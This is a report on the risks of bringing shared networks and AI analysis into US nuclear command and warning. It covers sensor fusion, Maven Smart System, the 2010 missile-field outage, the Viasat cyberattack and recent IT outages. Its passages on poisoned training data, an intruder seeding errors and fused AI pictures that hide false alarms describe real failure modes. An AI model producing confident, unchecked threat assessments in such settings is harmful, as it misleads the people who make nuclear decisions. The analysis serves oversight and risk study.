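Satellites far from Earth detect a missile most easily while its engines are burning. Afterward the warhead is small and much cooler, so a distant sensor can easily lose it. The Space Force is therefore adding infrared satellites in lower orbits, which are close enough to follow missiles for longer. They should also help with hypersonic gliders, which fly too low for a distant radar to detect until late in their flight. Missile defense crews need continuous tracking more than nuclear commanders do, because an interceptor has to hit the warhead, while a president mainly needs to know that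 an attack is coming and how large it is.

The radars also vary in purpose. The large early-warning radars detect missiles heading toward North America or Europe. Saltini and colleagues also count the AN/TPY-2, a transportable missile defense radar, among the sensors for nuclear warning. In one mode, it detects missiles as they rise, and in the other, it guides interceptors toward a descending warhead. They also include the E-3 Sentry, a radar aircraft that conventional commanders use to monitor the airspace around a battle. An E-3 might help by showing that a suspicious track is only an aircraft, but it is much less useful than the large radars for deciding whether a nuclear attack is under way.

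Software on the ground turns the satellites' readings into a warning. It has to distinguish a missile's heat from heat and light from other sources, such as fires and sunlight on clouds, and estimate where the missile came from and where it is going. As in 1980, comparing the heat with that of earlier launches helps identify the missile.

The Space Force is replacing much of this software through the Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE) program. Hays reports that FORGE should make missile warning more resilient and combine data better. He adds that the ground systems are becoming more complex and doing more of the work of connecting many networks. In 2022, the Air Force's head of space acquisition, Frank Calvelli, told his staff to deliver ground systems before or alongside the satellites they serve. A new satellite is of limited use until the software that reads its data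 is ready.

Another set of computers, the Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system, combines the sensors' reports and assesses the threat. Officers at NORAD and the other command posts use the results.

### When two sensors count as two

The rule that officers look for confirmation from two different kinds of sensor already existed in June 1980, when SAC's crews started their engines although no sensor had detected anything. Saltini and colleagues write that the US system issues an alert only after at least two independent sensor systems have detected a threat. They must mean a confirmed warning, because a radar may not detect a missile until minutes after a satellite does, and officers start conferring before the radar can confirm the launch.

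The rule protects well against a fault in one sensor, but not against a fault in a computer that handles both reports. The two reports are independent only if they come from separate sensors and reach the officer through separate equipment and software.

In 1979 and 1980, the direct lines from the sensors provided this separation, and officers caught both errors by comparing NORAD's report with data that NORAD's computers had not processed. Today's staff can still bypass the software by telephoning the sensor sites to confirm a report. Public sources do not make clear how much unprocessed data they can also see on their own screens.

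### What AI fusion would change

Hays describes how AI in CJADC2 would merge missile-warning and missile-defense data. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to confirm threats faster and reduce false alarms. They infer this from officials' statements and do not document a system in use.

Fusion software has to determine which detections belong to the same object. If a satellite detects a hot plume and a radar later detects an object where the missile should be, the software combines the two detections into one track. It then estimates the object's path, classifies it, and may direct another sensor to observe it.

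If done well, this would have made some past alarms less likely. In October 1979, a radar in Oregon detected an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit and reported it as a missile launch. The alarm escalated to a threat assessment conference. Software might have identified the rocket body in seconds by comparing the radar's detection with a good catalog of orbiting objects and with data from satellites that had detected no launch. In the submarine launch of March 1980, the missile was real but its direction was uncertain. Another sensor viewing it from a different angle could have narrowed down its path sooner.

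But the software can also join two unrelated detections. Suppose a satellite registers a large industrial fire as a launch, and a few minutes later a radar detects a falling rocket body roughly where the missile would be. Each detection would look doubtful by itself, but if the software joins them, the officer sees one missile that two kinds of sensor have confirmed.

Letting the software direct the sensors can also make their reports less independent. If a satellite's report makes a radar search one patch of sky and accept a fainter echo than usual, the radar is more likely to find something there. Its confirmation then depends partly on the report it was supposed to check. This is a reasonable way to guide an interceptor, since a crew that waits for a clear echo may miss its chance to fire. For nuclear warning, however, at least one sensor should search without using the other sensors'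 reports.

The benefits and dangers of wider sharing therefore depend largely on where the data are combined.

| What the command posts receive | Benefit | Effect of one serious fault |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from more sensors, processed separately | More independent checks | One false report, which the others may contradict |
| One fused picture, plus direct sensor data | Faster and more complete tracking, with a way to check it | The same false picture everywhere, until someone compares it with the sensors |
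| One fused picture only | The simplest display | The same false picture everywhere, with little to contradict it |

The third arrangement would remove the clues that officers used in June 1980, when they grew suspicious partly because SAC and the Pentagon were seeing different numbers. If one fusion program supplies the picture to every post, a false attack will look the same at each one. Officers who telephone one another will find that their screens agree and may take this as confirmation. A regional commander on CJADC2 might see the same tracks and alert his own forces, making the attack look even more real to everyone else.

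The fused picture could also hide a real attack. Software that has learned to discard unusual readings as noise may discard the readings from an unfamiliar type of missile. With direct feeds, a satellite operator might still notice the launch and report it.

In 1980, SAC's officers could call NORAD and ask whether its sensors had seen anything. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* also argues that if an AI model produced the assessment, such a call might not establish whether the warning was real, because the officers at NORAD might not know how the model reached its conclusion. In 1980, people gave great weight to a screen of random numbers even though they had sensor data that contradicted it. They would probably find a detailed and plausible picture of an attack harder to reject.

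Hart and Goldwater asked whether officers could have recognized a real attack if stray data had come first. An intruder with access to one shared feed might be able to make officers distrust the system by introducing a series of obvious errors, without having to fake a convincing attack. An enemy could then attack while the officers were looking for the fault.

False warnings would be harder to identify during a large conventional war. Officers in 1980 could dismiss the false counts partly because the sensors were detecting no launches. In a large war, the satellites would detect real launches every day, many of them by countries with nuclear weapons. An officer checking a false report of 20 missiles against the satellite data might find 12 real missiles in the same region, and would have to work out whether any of them were among the 20 reported. More sensors and better software would help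 most in this situation, but their errors would also be hardest to spot.

A fusion program could serve conventional users without replacing the older checks. NORAD could continue to receive the main satellite and radar reports over separate lines and keep a simpler program, written by different people, to assess them. If the two programs disagreed, officers would know at once that something was wrong. This would cost more than relying on one program, and officers would need practice with the simpler one to trust it in an emergency.

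Testing would also be harder than it was in 1980. The separate test center worked because engineers could build a working copy of NORAD's computers. A program that draws on dozens of networks behaves differently as those networks change, so a realistic test site would have to imitate all of them. Conventional users will want frequent updates so that the program can recognize new drones and missiles. Engineers would have to test every update for its effect on nuclear warning before it reached the live system, or give NORAD a version that changes less often.

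## Maven Smart System: shared data and AI analysis

The US military still mostly just plans to use AI to merge missile warnings, but it already uses AI to analyze data in conventional wars. Its main tool for this is Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir supplies. The software grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to bring AI to troops. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains how the system works, based partly on unpublished Palantir documents.

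### From a sensor to a proposed strike

Maven takes in data from many sources, which can include drone video, several kinds of radar, intercepted signals and documents. Central Command, which directs US forces in the Middle East, connected the software to 179 data sources in 2024, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson that CSIS cites.

Many sensors record data in their own formats. A radar may record the truck as a direction and a distance, while an intelligence report describes it in a sentence. To show both on one map, the software has to translate them into a common data model, a set of standard categories such as "vehicle" or "airfield", with standard fields for place and time. Palantir calls its version an "ontology". The software can then attach the video, the radar track and the report to a single record of the truck that everyone with access can see.

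Computer-vision programs search the video for objects that look like targets and draw a yellow box around each one. An analyst confirms or corrects the label. The military collects far more video than its analysts could watch without this help. In 2022 an executive at Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images.

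Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, let users ask questions in ordinary English, search documents and look for patterns in thousands of detections. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven at the government's mapping and imagery agency, told Manson that the models can also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible responses. Questions about intentions and responses are much closer to what a president would ask in a nuclear crisis than whether an object is a truck.

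After an analyst confirms the launcher as a target, the software lists the aircraft and other weapons that could strike it and compares their distance, fuel and time to strike. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a person picks one, orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same program. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said this work used to require eight or nine systems.

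Maven has made targeting much faster. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in an Army corps matched the performance of a targeting staff of more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. CSIS reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, ten times what had been possible before. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Stanley later gave a total of 13,000 targets in 38 days.

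These figures measure how fast the military struck, not how often its targets were correct. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, which shows how little time there may be to check what the software finds. Each target could have received more than 86 seconds of attention, because many people work at once and planners had probably chosen many of the targets before the war.

### A permanent program without a clear framework

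Maven has spread quickly. In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year contract to provide it to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces in a region or for a type of mission (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A year later it reportedly had over 20,000 users. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said the number rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September. In October the Marine Corps made it available to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

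On March 9, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a program of record, a formally approved program with its own place in the budget. He wanted AI-enabled decision-making to be the "cornerstone" of the CJADC2 strategy. He moved oversight of Maven to Stanley's office and asked for options for placing Maven permanently under a possible CJADC2 program office.

DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* reports that the department requested more than $2 billion for the budget line that contains Maven, roughly eight times the fiscal 2026 amount of about $240 million. Over $1.5 billion of the request would expand access to Maven. The department plans to ask for more than $1.9 billion in each of the following four years. Congress decides how much to provide. In September, Mazol said that Congress was also considering a request for government-owned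 data centers, because the department cannot train AI on classified data in commercial ones.

About a year before this request became public, GAO had found that the department lacked a framework to guide its spending on CJADC2 or to track progress. For GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025), auditors interviewed officials from all 11 combatant commands, and several commands could not explain how their projects contributed to CJADC2. The department had listed 12 functions that CJADC2 systems should perform, which GAO considered an improvement, but it had no way to measure its progress toward them. Officials in charge of CJADC2 told GAO that they lacked the authority to remove some obstacles, such as overly strict classification.

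The department partly accepted the recommendation to create a framework. It said its process for managing related programs as a group would provide the necessary information once that process matured. GAO agreed that this could largely work if the department added clear guidance and a way to measure progress.

Feinberg's proposed program office could address part of the problem, and officials promise "clear lines of accountability" in the fiscal 2027 budget documents. But in 2026 CSIS still listed GAO's criticisms among the problems the Pentagon had to solve. The gap also affects nuclear command, because a nuclear staff could come to rely on a conventional tool that nobody is tracking.

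### What is public about Maven at STRATCOM

The military already uses Maven in every combatant command, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). This presumably includes STRATCOM, although Bloomberg also describes these commands as regional theaters, and STRATCOM has no region.

Even if STRATCOM uses Maven, it may do so only for its conventional work. Officials have not publicly described any use of Maven to assess a nuclear attack, write a nuclear plan or send a nuclear order.

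CSIS reports that the Joint Staff in the Pentagon also uses Maven. The Joint Staff runs the command center that would send a president's nuclear order, but CSIS does not identify which offices use the software, so the users may have no connection to that center.

STRATCOM has its own data project, Global Data Integration, which GAO says provides data, analysis and communications to other commands and the armed services. GAO also lists the nuclear command system among efforts that could help CJADC2, but found it unclear how much any of them contributed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* reports that NC3 already uses simpler forms of AI in its early-warning sensors.

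General Cotton, then the head of STRATCOM, told military intelligence and technology staff in October 2024 that he wanted tools to help leaders respond to complex situations when time was short (Cotton (2024), in *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address*). He said his staff still entered too much data by hand and struggled with incompatible formats and slow approvals for new software. He asked the agencies that own data to treat it as belonging to the whole government.

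Cotton also said that better AI would allow "a more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities". He insisted that AI must never make the decisions itself.

His successor, Admiral Correll, has described more specific uses. He wants AI to give leaders earlier warning by spotting signs of change before a human analyst could, and he wants to combine data from space sensors with other intelligence. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports that he also sees a use for wargaming systems that can quickly model possible missions. Correll said that AI would not replace people for key decisions and that the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in adopting such technology.

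Some of these uses could make nuclear war less likely. If software detected unusual missile movements two days before an analyst would have, officials would have two more days to find out whether they were part of an exercise, or to call the other government. A wargame might also show a president that a tempting strike would probably lead to a much larger war.

Cotton also asked for research on the dangers, including the "indirect integration of AI into nuclear decision-making processes". He did not elaborate, but the phrase fits software like Maven, because a president could make every nuclear decision himself and still base it on information his staff got from AI.

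### A wrong common picture

Suppose the United States is fighting a conventional war against a country that carries nuclear missiles on trucks. In this example, which uses invented numbers, drones and satellites observe 10,000 large vehicles each day, 20 of which are missile launchers. A computer-vision program correctly identifies 19 of the 20, but also mistakes one in 200 of the other vehicles for a launcher. That produces about 50 false detections, so the program flags about 69 vehicles as launchers.

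In the first days of the war, analysts check every detection and remove the false ones, which leaves 19 launchers on the map. Then the fighting intensifies, and they have time to check only half of the detections. About 25 false launchers stay on the map, which now shows 44. The analysts' heavier workload alone has made it look as though the enemy has more than doubled the number of nuclear missiles in the field.

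A regional commander may report this surge to Washington, and STRATCOM's intelligence staff may see it on the same map. The president could then hear that the enemy is preparing a nuclear strike, even though the warning satellites and launch systems are all working properly. The rule that two kinds of sensor must confirm an attack would not help much, because it applies to missiles in flight. The satellites would correctly show no launch, as they would if the enemy were still preparing one.

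An enemy could also cause such errors on purpose. Researchers have warned about "poisoned" data, inaccurate algorithms and misplaced trust in AI, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*. IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, reports that speakers at a deterrence symposium said some of the data used to train decision-support systems was of questionable quality and could lead to escalatory decisions.

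Software like Maven can also help analysts catch errors. An analyst who can open the radar track, the video and the intelligence report for a supposed launcher in one place may see within seconds that it is a crane. Previously, the analyst might have had to collect printouts from several terminals. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data. The benefit depends largely on whether commanders use the time saved to check targets more carefully or to process more of them.

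### Agreement between staffs that share an analysis

A president told that an enemy is preparing a nuclear strike will probably ask whether other staffs agree, and might hear from a regional command, the Joint Staff and STRATCOM. If all three have read the same AI analysis, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that officials initially think there is a 5 percent chance that the enemy is preparing a strike. Each staff would report preparations 80 percent of the time if they were real and 10 percent of the time if they were not. If three staffs analyze the evidence independently and all report preparations, the chance that they are right is:

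(0.05 × 0.8³) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8³ + 0.95 × 0.1³) ≈ 0.96

If the three have all passed on one analysis, the president has really received one report, and the exponents disappear.

| What the president hears (illustrative) | Chance that the enemy is preparing a strike |
|---|---|
| No report yet | 5% |
| One staff reports preparations | 30% |
| Three independent staffs report them | 96% |
| Three staffs pass on the same analysis | 30% |

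A president who mistakes the last case for the third would be almost certain of something that is probably false. Real staffs would fall in between, since they have their own experts and some of their own sources.

The overlap may be hard to see. Three officers who ask the same language model about the same data may get differently worded answers and add their own details before sending reports, which would then look like separate pieces of work.

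Maven makes this more likely because it replaces older tools. Stanley said that it had taken the place of "six, eight, ten" data analysis systems (Croxton 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). Staff who no longer copy data between those systems will make fewer copying errors, but they will also have fewer chances to notice when data in two systems conflict.

Cotton described contradictory data as even worse than missing data, and he is right for a planner who needs to know where a bomber is. But in June 1980, contradictory numbers on different screens helped officers recognize a false alarm. As with missile warning, a few analysts could keep working from the original sensor data with different software. STRATCOM could also require every report to name the data and the AI model behind it, so that a senior officer could tell whether three reports came from the same source.

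### Losing a model or a supplier

Maven's language tools originally depended on one model, Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks. In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disputed the terms of use. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful purposes" and said that relying on Claude was a security risk.

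The department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and on March 6 its chief information officer ordered staff to remove the company's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). At the time, US forces were using Claude in the war with Iran. Stanley said it would take over a month just to begin the change, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

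Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, admitted that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor". He said he could not simply turn on other models, because connecting software to classified systems takes a lot of work.

On September 10, about a week after the 180 days ran out, Michael said that Maven had switched "months ago" and that about 90 percent of the department's classified work had moved (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In October, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI with no effect on operations (Stan 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

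In the legal dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, a federal judge in California ruled in the summer that the Pentagon had acted illegally. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reports that an appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon, 2–1, on September 25 in a separate case under a different law. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear that case, which Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November.

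The switch is fairly good evidence that Maven can keep working after losing a model. The military kept using the software throughout a war, and Michael said its users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found another model, Grok, much faster. However, Michael and Sankar both had reason to describe the change as painless. The department had months to make it and could keep using Claude in the meantime.

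A cyberattack or a newly discovered flaw could force officials to turn off a model immediately. If this happened during a nuclear crisis, which might last only hours or days, STRATCOM's staff would have to work without the model or use one they did not know well. Scientific American notes that every AI model fails in its own ways. An officer who had learned when to distrust one model would have to learn this again for its replacement during the crisis.

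Michael's remedy is to keep several models available, which protects against losing any one of them. Staff could also compare the models' answers. But the models would still receive the same data through Maven, so if a vehicle were mislabeled, they would all use the wrong label.

Palantir would be much harder to replace than a model, because it supplies the software that connects the system's parts. Officials from several organizations told GAO they feared the department could become locked in to certain vendors, having seen how much it relied on one contractor's AI software in its experiments. Google, an earlier partner in Project Maven, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir replaced it before the military had over 100,000 people using the system.

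In August 2026, Feinberg told officials to spend up to $243.9 million more on Palantir services through March 2027, according to *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo* (Vincent, 2026). He justified the spending by citing the company's help with weapons production and did not mention Maven.

If Maven failed, its users would lose their map, target list and planning tools at the same time, and some of the older systems might no longer be available as backups. STRATCOM could test how much this would affect its nuclear work by running a nuclear exercise with Maven switched off.

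## The 2010 missile-field outage and the 2022 Viasat attack

On October 23, 2010, the launch crews of one squadron at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost normal contact with all 50 of their Minuteman III missiles for about 45 minutes. The network that failed served only the nuclear force, whereas the February 2022 attack on the satellite internet company Viasat worked through a shared network and cut off customers in Ukraine and across Europe.

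### How one card cut off 50 missiles

The squadron's five underground launch control centers communicate with its missiles through buried cables. Each center normally controls ten missiles but can contact all 50, so if one center fails, another can take over its missiles. The 50 missiles made up a ninth of the Minuteman force at the time.

Borja (2020), in *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing*, draws on Air Force investigation records to explain how one fault could disable all five centers. The centers share a communication channel and take turns transmitting. In a simplified example, each center gets one second in every five. If one center's computer also transmits during the other four seconds, its signal collides with those of the other centers, and none of them can get a message through even if their own equipment is working.

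On October 23, one center "didn't wait to take its turn", Air Force spokesman Lieutenant Colonel John Thomas said in an official account (Cronk, 2010, *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say*). He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the result was like 50 people trying to talk at once on the same walkie-talkie frequency.

Investigators traced the fault to a replacement circuit card in that center's computer. They found that the card was an eighth of an inch short of being fully seated in its slot, according to Associated Press' *Margin for error 1/8 of an inch in nuclear world*, which quotes their report of November 15, 2010. VICE News, whose reporter reviewed Air Force emails, internal reports and telephone transcripts, gives the gap as a sixteenth of an inch. A maintenance worker had installed the card about ten hours earlier. Either the worker had not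 pushed it in properly or vibration had shaken it loose. (Some early reports, including Arms Control Wonk's *Out of Control* (2010), blamed a power failure, but Air Force officials said there had not been one.)

The crews knew none of this at the time. Their equipment listed the missiles as "down", which showed that contact had failed but not why. Shortly before 2 a.m., a lieutenant called a support center and said he had no idea what was happening. At 3:17 a.m., an officer woke a colonel and first assured him that "nothing has inadvertently launched and nobody is dead". Security forces checked all 50 sites with cameras, and physical inspections took several more hours.

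The crews ended the outage by isolating the fault and moving control of all 50 missiles to one center. This took 46 minutes, according to Roosevelt's *Command Closes In On Root Cause of October Nuke Incident*. Three of the other centers soon rejoined the network, and the Air Force kept the last one offline for study.

### Launching, or stopping a launch, during the outage

That week, Associated Press (2010) reported the Air Force's statement that it had never lost the ability to launch the missiles. Bruce Blair, a nuclear security researcher and former Minuteman launch officer, disagreed. In *Why Our Nuclear Weapons Can Be Hacked* (2017), an essay reprinted by Asharq Al-Awsat, he wrote that the crews could not have fired the missiles on the president's orders, or known whether an enemy was trying to fire them.

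Blair and the Air Force may both be right, because they were describing different ways to launch the missiles. Blair meant launch by the underground crews, while the Air Force was counting the airborne command post, which can launch the missiles by radio if it is aloft and within range. Thomas's statement that the missiles' wartime capability "was never affected" is still too strong, because the squadron had lost its normal means of launch.

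The airborne backup also raised a problem of negative control. Borja explains that the ground centers normally send the missiles a continuous signal that blocks launch commands from the aircraft. They could not send this signal while the channel was jammed, so if someone had imitated the aircraft's launch command, the underground crews could not have blocked it.

The imitator would still have needed valid codes, and the launch crews do not hold all the codes that a launch requires. The outage therefore removed one safeguard and left others in place. But it shows how a fault that only blocks messages can weaken negative control as well as positive control when a system relies on a constant signal to prevent a launch.

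### A fault the Air Force had seen before

The investigators wrote that the scenario "sounded very familiar." On June 5, 1998, the Air Force had briefly lost the ability to monitor a whole squadron while workers installed circuit cards in a missile base computer, and it happened again on August 28. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports similar faults at bases in Montana and North Dakota in the late 1990s.

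After the 1998 incidents, engineers recommended changing how workers installed the cards and looking into hardware changes. The Air Force never carried out some of these recommendations, including one to lay a straightedge across the tops of the cards after replacing any of them, to see whether one stuck out. The 2010 investigators thought this check "may have prevented the situation completely".

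In 2011 the Air Force spent more than $10 million on repairs, according to Borja. It added hardware to detect jamming of the line between the centers, updated the operating software, and bought mechanical parts to seat cards properly and hold them in place. The jamming detector is probably the most valuable addition, since it should help crews find any center that transmits out of turn, whatever the cause.

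President Barack Obama also ordered a wider investigation into whether hackers could interfere with the missiles. Investigators finished their 88-page report, "Red Domino", in December 2011, and it remains classified. Blair wrote, citing officials involved, that the investigation had found internet connections at the silos that hackers could have used to shut down the missiles' guidance systems, leaving the missiles useless for days or weeks. Robert Morris, a retired Air Force colonel who helped write the report, told VICE News that "everything came back clean". VICE News also says the missile system has no direct connection to the internet. Morris had firsthand knowledge, but he was also defending the system he had inspected, and outsiders cannot determine which account is right without the report.

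The Air Force counted the five centers as backups for one another, but they shared a channel, which was a common cause of failure. A fault in one center jammed the channel for all five almost at once, and the crews contained the problem by disconnecting that center. Keeping the network separate from conventional users did not help, because the fault began inside it.

The 2010 outage is direct evidence about NC3, because the equipment was part of it, but it does not show that a shared network would have done better. The fault did not spread to the other 400 Minuteman missiles, and it might have spread further on a wider network. Andrew Futter, a nuclear scholar at the University of Leicester, told VICE News that modernization could make simple fixes, such as reinserting a loose card, much harder. A crew that can find and disconnect a faulty launch control center has an advantage over one that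 must wait for a software company to diagnose the problem.

### How the Viasat attack spread

Viasat's KA-SAT satellite provides internet service across Europe. In early 2022, another company, Skylogic, was still running one part of the network for Viasat, which mainly served households. Viasat had bought the business in April 2021 and had not finished taking it over.

Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) reports that at about 3:02 a.m. UTC on February 24, as Russia began its full-scale invasion, modems in Ukraine started flooding the network with malicious traffic, making it hard for other customers to stay connected. Staff forced the offending modems offline, but others joined the attack. Meanwhile, the number of connected modems was slowly falling.

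At about 4:15, modems began dropping off the network in much larger numbers, this time across Europe. Over the next 45 minutes or so, tens of thousands disconnected and did not attempt to reconnect.

An intruder had entered through a badly configured remote-access device, reached the part of the network from which operators manage customers' modems, and sent ordinary management commands to many modems at once. The modems could not detect that the commands came from an intruder, so they carried them out, overwriting data they needed to connect. Viasat found no sign that anyone had tampered with its software or damaged the satellite.

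The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents* reports that in 2023 officials from Viasat and the US National Security Agency (NSA) described the attack as two separate incidents. This fits Viasat's earlier account of a flood of traffic alongside the destructive commands.

Repairs took weeks, although the destructive part of the attack lasted less than an hour. Viasat stabilized most of the network within hours and all of it within several days, but many customers stayed offline for longer. A factory reset could restore a damaged modem. Some customers received an update over the air, while others had to wait for a new modem. By March 30, Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements.

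### The intended victims and the others

US officials told reporters in March 2022 that the Russian military was responsible for the attack, according to reports collected by Steinbrecher in *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*. In May, the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union publicly blamed Russia. The US government said Russia had meant to disrupt Ukrainian command and control, and that the effects had spilled over into other countries. The timing supports that account of Russia's aim, since communications in Ukraine mattered most to Russia in the first hours of the invasion.

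| Users | What they shared | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Customers in Ukraine on the consumer part of the network | The modem management system | Most active modems stopped working |
| Customers elsewhere in Europe on the same part | The modem management system | Tens of thousands of modems stopped working |
| Operators of German wind turbines | The same satellite service | Lost remote monitoring of about 5,800 turbines |
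| Government and mobile customers managed directly by Viasat | The satellite | None |
| Customers of other Viasat networks | The company | None |

The turbines could keep generating electricity under their own controls, but their operators had lost the link they used to monitor and adjust them remotely.

The disruption to monitoring of German turbines was probably a side effect, since Russia had little obvious reason to seek it on the day it invaded Ukraine. The attackers may have been unable to separate Ukrainian modems from the rest. But they may have been able to and not bothered, or may have welcomed some disruption in countries that supported Ukraine, so "unintended" may be too generous a word. Viasat calls the commands "targeted" but does not explain whether the attackers chose modems by country, by type or in some other way.

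Even within Ukraine, the attackers hit far more people than they needed to if their purpose was military. They could disable most of the modems together, so they did not have to identify which ones belonged to soldiers or officials. A shared network can make an attack easier, but also harder to confine to its target.

### What the attack suggests about shared nuclear links

Viasat's government customers used the same satellite as the German wind farms but kept their service because they were outside the part of the network where the intruder could send commands. Assessing the risk to nuclear communications on a shared satellite therefore also requires knowing who can change the settings of each user group's terminals, and whether those people use the same management system. Officials have not disclosed this for the large satellite networks that the Space Force is buying.

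The resemblance to NC3 is otherwise limited. The attack mostly disabled household modems that were not built to withstand a determined military attacker, and the intruder got in through an error that nuclear certification is meant to catch. Nuclear forces also have other ways to transmit an order. The attack blocked messages without creating false ones, so it is not evidence that an intruder could forge a warning or a launch order.

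The slow recovery is more relevant. Suppose an intruder disabled the satellite terminals on a group of bombers in a similar way. Technicians might replace them in hours if the base had spares. If they had to order new ones, the crews would have to use other links for the rest of the crisis. Operators could restore the network itself much sooner, but that would not help a crew whose terminal no longer worked.

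A nuclear user on the damaged part of the Viasat network would have lost its link without being the target, as the turbine operators did. This is close to what Acton calls an incidental attack, though he was writing about attackers who strike systems with a known military use. An attacker who breaks into a commercial network may not know that a nuclear command is among its customers.

Finding the cause also took time. Viasat published its account nearly five weeks after the attack. If US officials lost a nuclear link on the first morning of a major war, they could not wait that long to decide what the loss meant.

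### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

An ordinary software update can spread faster than the attack on Viasat did. On July 19, 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running its Falcon software. The update was available from 4:09 to 5:27 a.m. UTC, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. In those 78 minutes, it crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, an average of nearly 110,000 a minute.

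Falcon watches for signs of an attack, and CrowdStrike regularly sends it new descriptions of what to look for. The Hacker News (2024) reports that the crash happened mainly because a new file made Falcon look for a 21st input when the program had been given only 20. Falcon tried to read the missing input from memory that it should not have touched, and because it runs deep inside Windows, the whole computer crashed. CrowdStrike had relied partly on tests from March, which had not exposed the problem.

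Microsoft said that the 8.5 million machines were less than 1 percent of all Windows devices, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. The outage still disrupted hospitals and airlines, because the organizations that buy this kind of protection are often the ones whose computers other people most depend on.

CrowdStrike stopped the spread by withdrawing the file. Computers that were switched off at the time were unaffected, as were those running Linux or macOS, which do not use the file (*Technical Details on Today’s Outage*). But withdrawing the file did not repair machines that had already crashed, and technicians had to fix many of them by hand because they kept restarting and crashing again. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99 percent of Windows machines were back online by July 29, ten days later.

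No public evidence shows that the update affected NC3. Launch centers presumably do not take automatic updates from a security company over the internet. The newer planning and display programs on conventional networks are more like the systems it did affect, since their users want frequent changes and may run the same security software on every machine. If a nuclear staff used such a program and kept a second copy as a backup, one bad update could disable both copies within minutes.

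A backup with different software, like the one NORAD switched to in June 1980, would keep working. Sending an update to a few machines first would also help. If CrowdStrike had started with 1 percent of the machines, it could have discovered the fault after about 85,000 crashes instead of 8.5 million.

### The outages of November 2026

Last month, several large organizations had outages within a week. The Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes the main ones.

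| Date | Organization | What failed | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 11 | Microsoft | Email and other workplace services | A server upgrade, and a hidden defect in an earlier network fix |
| November 13 | Federal Aviation Administration | A communications network, which stopped flights nationwide for over four hours | A network malfunction |
| November 16 | JPMorgan Chase | Some banking transactions | A software bug |
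| November 17 | Apple | Its app store, music and support services | An internal update |
| November 17 | National Security Agency | An internal network for classified communications | Routine maintenance, according to the agency |

The government and the companies reported no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. (An anonymous person familiar with the incident said that a cyberattack did breach an unclassified CIA system that month but involved no classified information.) It would therefore be wrong to treat these incidents as one failure that spread between organizations.

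Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, gave Fox News a more specific explanation for the NSA outage. He said organizations had been patching their systems since an alert in October about flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. AI had helped find the flaws. Clayton said some systems did "not come back up" after patching, and that this had happened at the NSA. His account is compatible with the agency's reference to routine maintenance, since its staff could have installed the patches during scheduled work.

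The evidence for the other outages is weaker. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, reports that banks had also linked their problems to fixes for flaws found by AI. In its public explanation, JPMorgan Chase mentioned only a software bug. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage, but did not explain what its original network fix was for.

For the NSA, the shared element was a widely used programming language. The trouble spread through people because, once researchers announced the flaws, technicians in many organizations had to change their systems in the same few weeks. When a patch broke a system, the outage stayed within that organization and ended when the staff there repaired it.

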